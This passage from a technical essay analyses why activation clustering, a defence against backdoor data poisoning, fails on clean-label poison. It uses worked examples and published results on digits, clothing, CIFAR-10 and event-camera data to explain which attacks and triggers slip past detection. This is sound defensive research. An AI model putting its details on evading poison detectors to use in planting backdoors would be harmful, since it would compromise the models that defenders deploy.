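K-means separates poison only if it lies far enough from the clean examples, and the smaller its share of the class, the farther away it has to be. If the largest other variation in the class has a standard deviation of 4, poison that makes up 10% of the class has to lie about 10.6 from the clean examples. The poisoned stop signs are well beyond that distance, and the poisoned speed-limit signs fall just short of it. If K-means could just barely separate mislabelled poison at 5% of the class in this network, clean-label poison would have to make up about 17%.

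The real distance could be smaller than 10, because training does less to make the network learn the trigger when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. The network can fit a stop sign labelled "speed limit" only by using the square or memorising the picture, but it can fit a speed-limit sign with the same label from the sign's content alone. If the third neuron responded to the square with 3 instead of 10, the poisoned signs would lie only 3 from the clean ones.

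But then the attack would fail too. The output layer doubles the third activation, so a stop sign with a square would score 6 for "speed limit" and 10 for "stop". The backdoor works only if the response to the square is above 5, and k-means can use that response to find the poison. The distance between poisoned and clean examples could still be small, since an output layer that multiplied the third activation by 20 would only need a response above 0.5.

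### Why the retraining test clears it

Suppose a class has 6,000 speed-limit signs, the attacker has put a yellow square on 600 of them, and k-means puts exactly those 600 in the smaller cluster. The defender removes them, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the 600 signs. The new network has learned to recognize speed-limit signs from the other 5,400, and it has not learned to associate the square with any class.

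| Removed cluster | Classified as label | Most common other class | Other classes | ExRe score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 speed-limit signs with squares | 570 | 18 | 12 | 32 | Clean |
| 600 stop signs with squares | 12 | 540 | 48 | 0.02 | Poisoned |

The test measures whether the removed examples look like their label, and the poisoned signs do. A defender who trusts the score of 32 would return them to the training set and deploy a network with a working backdoor.

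The relative size rule would have flagged this cluster, because it holds 10% of the class and the rule's limit is 35%. If the defender then rechecks the cluster by retraining, as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows, the recheck wrongly clears it. For clean-label poison, the retraining test, which Chen and colleagues judged best, is therefore worse than the quick size rule it is supposed to improve on.

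The distance rule fails in the same way. A speed-limit sign with a square is 10 from the speed-limit median and 17.3 from the stop-sign median, so it passes because it is closer to the median of its own label. The size rule and the silhouette score don't depend on what the examples look like, so they can still flag a clean-label cluster.

None of the clean-label experiments described below used exclusionary reclassification, so this argument rests on how the test works. Experiments with cluster impurity, which blurs a cluster's images, give it some support. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* reports that, on handwritten digits with a small square trigger, cluster impurity had an average AUC of 0.964 on mislabelled poison but 0.488, no better than chance, on clean-label poison. Blurring the trigger on a real 3 still leaves a 3, so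 the model's prediction stays the same.

The retraining test might catch some clean-label attacks. According to *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026), one early attack altered pictures to make their content harder to recognise, which made the network depend more on the trigger. If a retrained network gave only 250 of the 600 removed pictures their label and assigned 280 to one other class, the ExRe score would be 250/280, or about 0.9, and the test would flag the cluster. The alteration would have strengthened the backdoor but weakened the protection that correct labels give against the test.

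A person looking at the cluster would notice a yellow square on every sign but could easily miss a fainter change. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples with altered images and unchanged labels.

### How much of the class is poisoned?

The failure often isn't caused by too few poisoned examples. At the same dataset poisoning rate, clean-label poison makes up at least as large a share of the target class as mislabelled poison, because clean-label poisoning adds no examples to the class. These are the shares on CIFAR-10.

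| Dataset poisoning rate | Within-class share, mislabelled | Within-class share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |

If a clean-label attack targets one of 10 equal classes, poisoning 10% of the dataset puts the trigger in every picture in that class, so k-means has no clean examples to separate from the poisoned ones. With 100 equal classes, this happens at a poisoning rate of 1%.

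BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, includes clean-label attacks ranging from the label-consistent attack, which uses a small visible trigger, to SIG, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. With the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored network classified 99% of a set of clean pictures correctly at a 5% poisoning rate but only 92% at 10%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a poorer fit to clean pictures at the higher rate. If their rates refer to the whole training set, the drop may have a more specific cause, because at 10% the network would have trained on no clean pictures of the target class. The seven-point fall in the table is about what would follow if it got most of that class wrong. Activation clustering would then have had no clean examples in that class to separate from the poison, so a poor result at this rate would not show how well it handles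 smaller amounts of clean-label poison.

Clean-label attackers often poison a large share of examples because the attack needs it to succeed. Guo, Tondi and Barni made each of the ten digits the target in turn. Their clean-label attack reached their 90% success threshold for only three digits at shares from 7% to 13%, and for five at 19% or more.

### Results on digits and clothing

Guo, Tondi and Barni ran activation clustering on these successful attacks with the same size rule. They also tested clean-label attacks on small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with a brightness ramp across the whole image as the trigger.

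| Within-class poison share | Digits: successful attacks | Digits: true-positive rate | Digits: AUC | Clothing: successful attacks | Clothing: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3 of 10 | 0% | 0.533 | 3 of 10 | 0.618 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 0% | 0.528 | 3 of 10 | 0.513 |
| 13% | 3 of 10 | 0% | 0.610 | 3 of 10 | 0.940 |
| 19% | 5 of 10 | 38.4% | 0.746 | 4 of 10 | 1.000 |
| 26% | 5 of 10 | 92.9% | 0.959 | 5 of 10 | 1.000 |
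| 36% | 5 of 10 | 31.5% | 0.975 | 5 of 10 | 1.000 |
| 45% | 5 of 10 | 0% | 0.969 | 5 of 10 | 1.000 |

At poison shares of 7% and 10%, the method did little better than chance on both datasets, although every backdoor in the table worked. At 26%, it found nearly all the poison in the digit dataset. At larger shares, the poisoned cluster exceeds the size limit, as it did with mislabelled poison.

On digits, clean-label poison needed about twice the share that mislabelled poison did to reach a similar AUC. Mislabelled poison with the same trigger reached 0.757 at a share of 9.6% and 0.958 at 13.4%, while clean-label poison reached 0.746 at 18.6% and 0.959 at 25.8%. Under the separation condition, both pairs imply that the clean-label poison lay about three-quarters as far from the clean digits as the mislabelled poison did. This estimate is rough because the clean-label averages cover only three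 to five digits, and the digits that are easiest to attack may not be typical.

Averaged over all poison shares, activation clustering's AUC on digits was higher for clean-label poison (0.785) than for mislabelled poison (0.728), but the two averages are not comparable because they cover different shares. The mislabelled experiments included shares of 2.5% and 5%, where the method does badly, and 55%, where it ranks the clean examples as the suspicious ones. The table of clean-label results includes none of these.

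The clothing poison separated at a smaller share than the digit poison, perhaps because its brightness ramp was much steeper. The activations also came from a layer before the network's fully connected layers instead of the last hidden layer. That layer is closer to the input image, so it may retain more of a strong change in brightness. The ramp and the layer changed together, so the experiments don't show which mattered.

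CCA-UD, the density-based method from the same paper, caught at least 95% of the clean-label poison on digits and all of it on clothing, at every poisoning share in the table. Its test measures the trigger's effect on the network, which retraining doesn't, so it can detect poisoned examples even when their labels are correct.

### Why some clean-label poison separates anyway

Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images. They removed the images that activation clustering flagged, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and averaged the results over ten runs.

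| Attack | Test accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.2% → 90.2% | 91.2% → 4.3% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 94.7% → 94.7% | 89.7% → 89.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94.7% → 94.5% | 93.8% → 93.8% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94.5% → 94.1% | 93.7% → 93.8% |

The defence nearly eliminated the Narcissus backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three. All four attacks poisoned the same share of examples, so the difference must come from how distinct the poisoned examples were from the clean ones.

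Narcissus uses a trigger computed to push any picture strongly towards the target class. It probably also pushes pictures already in that class well beyond the ordinary members. In the three-neuron network, such a trigger might raise the speed-limit activation, turning (10, 0, 0) into (30, 0, 0). The sign would then be far from the rest of its class, even though its activations don't suggest another class.

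The three Wicked attacks use ordinary triggers and gain strength by choosing which pictures of the class to poison, so their triggers don't need to push the activations as far. Han and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their results for another method, SPECTRE, are consistent with it. SPECTRE ranks examples by how unusual their activations are for their class. It cut the success rate of Narcissus to 12% but left the Wicked attacks at 56% to 90%.

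Judging by the accuracy figures, activation clustering seems to have deleted very little in the Wicked runs. Han and colleagues say that it flags the smaller cluster in each class, but deleting about 40% of the training data would normally lower accuracy by more than half a point. In the Narcissus runs, accuracy fell by five points, so the method seems to have removed many clean pictures along with the poison. Han and colleagues report no removal counts for activation clustering.

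These attacks are hard for other defences as well. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from 20 pictures confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned, but the Wicked attacks still had success rates of 27% to 46% against it.

Poisoned pictures can also separate from clean ones when the network learns the trigger before the content. Wu and colleagues found that networks usually fitted poisoned pictures faster than clean ones under three attacks, including SIG, and that a stronger trigger widened the gap. A network that recognises poisoned pictures by their trigger may respond less to their content, which would move their activations further from those of clean pictures. The SIG evidence is weaker because those runs used a 10% poisoning rate. If that meant poisoning the whole target class, the comparison was between one class and the other nine.

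### Poison hidden in the timing

Riaño and colleagues studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time. Their data came from cameras that record each change in brightness at each pixel as a separate event. The attacker changed the timing of events in some recordings of the target class, but not their locations or number. Adding up the events over time therefore gives exactly the same picture with or without the trigger.

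The experiments covered three timing changes, three datasets and two types of network, with three training runs for each of the 18 combinations. Activation clustering closely followed the 2018 method, with a silhouette cut-off of 0.10. On N-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, the clustering used 592 poisoned recordings and 3,000 clean ones, so 16.5% of the examples were poisoned.

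Activation clustering found none of the poisoned examples in the six combinations that used the "concentrate" trigger, which squeezes all the events into one short burst. With the "shift" trigger, which moves the whole recording in time and hardly worked as an attack, detection was at chance level in five of six combinations.

The exceptions involved a third trigger, which moves events towards the start. Two combinations had average true-positive rates of 33% and 67%, each with a standard error of 33 points. Riaño and colleagues discount both results because they think a single run accounts for the effect. But the average is 67% when two of three runs find all the poison and the third finds none, so the method may sometimes work against this trigger.

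The zeros for "concentrate" are also hard to interpret. Riaño and colleagues measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, but activation clustering flags a whole cluster or nothing. On N-MNIST, a flagged cluster with 31 of the 3,000 clean recordings would exceed the 1% limit, however much poison it contained. The zeros could mean that k-means mixed the groups, that the silhouette test cleared the class, or that the split was good but left some clean recordings in the flagged cluster.

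Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, shows that the poison did leave a trace in at least some of the activations. Working from the same kind of activations, it caught all the "concentrate" poison in two of the six combinations. Riaño and colleagues suspected an artefact, because the clean recordings had gone through random alterations that are common in training, called augmentation, and the poisoned ones had not. They ran two checks:

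- They replaced the poison with augmented clean recordings. The AUC fell to 0.50 and 0.48, so augmentation alone did not separate anything.
- They augmented both the poisoned and the clean recordings. The AUC stayed at 1.00.

The changed timing was therefore the cause. In those two cases, activation clustering scored zero even though the data contained enough information to find all the poison. One was DVS-Gesture, a small dataset of hand gestures in which 48 of the target class's 97 recordings were poisoned. A perfect split would have given clusters of 48 and 49, so one misplaced recording could have changed which cluster was smaller.

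Averaging probably hid much of the signal elsewhere. Riaño and colleagues averaged each neuron's pulses over 16 time steps to get one list of activations per recording. This discards the order of the pulses. They also built a detector that uses only the spread of a recording's events over time, without a network. At the same 1% limit, it caught all the poison for two triggers and 93% to 94% for the third. They chose its measurements knowing what kind of trigger to expect, so an attacker who knew about the detector might avoid it.

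Attacks like "concentrate" could poison too few examples for k-means to separate. On N-MNIST, that attack succeeded every time with 59 poisoned recordings, or 1% of the class. Under the separation condition, k-means separates poison at that share only if it lies at least eight standard deviations from the clean examples.

### Poison without a trigger

Some clean-label attacks use no trigger. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker alters correctly labelled training examples so that the trained network misclassifies one particular input, such as an unaltered photograph of a frog that the attacker wants the network to call an airplane. Average accuracy hardly changes because the attack targets only that input.

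Han and colleagues ran three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images each, repeating every setting 20 times with different target images. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100% and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. They did not test activation clustering against these attacks, but the way the attacks work suggests how it would perform.

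Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope give the poisoned pictures activations close to those of the chosen photograph. Both target a defender who reuses an existing network and retrains only part of it. If the layers through the last hidden one stay fixed, the poisoned airplanes would lie near the frogs. Their activations would then resemble those of mislabelled poison, and k-means might separate them if they made up 10% of the class. A classifier retrained without them might also classify them as frogs, so the retraining test could flag the cluster. If the defender retrains the earlier layers too, the network can learn to tell the poisoned airplanes from frogs, and activation clustering may lose this advantage.

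Gradient matching works on networks trained from scratch. It alters pictures so that their combined effect on training pushes the network towards the wrong answer, so the poisoned pictures don't have to lie close together or near the frog in activation space. K-means would probably split the airplanes by some natural difference, with poison in both halves. The retraining check would then judge either half clean, since a network trained on the other airplanes should recognise most of the removed ones.

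In either case, activation clustering would not detect an attack that uses only a few poisoned examples. With five in a class of 5,000, the separation condition requires the poisoned and clean means to be about 25 standard deviations apart.

Partial removal may help more against clean-label attacks than against backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, yet the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 30% to 10%. That is six successes in 20 trials before removal and two after, so the result is suggestive at best. Backdoors often survive even when far more of the poisoned examples are removed, as they did in the networks with only 1% of the training set poisoned.

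### Was the method meant for this?

Clean-label attacks arguably fall outside what Chen and colleagues claimed for activation clustering. In their 2018 threat model, the attacker relabels examples from a source class, and their argument that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters depends on the features of that source class. Clean-label backdoors were also hardly known at the time, since the label-consistent attack dates from 2019. Guo, Tondi and Barni describe activation clustering as a method focused on corrupted labels.

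That is a fair response to the claim that the 2018 results were wrong, but it helps defenders less because they don't know in advance which kind of poison their data contains. Attackers who can't set the labels, as in NIST's malware example, have to use clean-label poison, which Chen and colleagues did not test.
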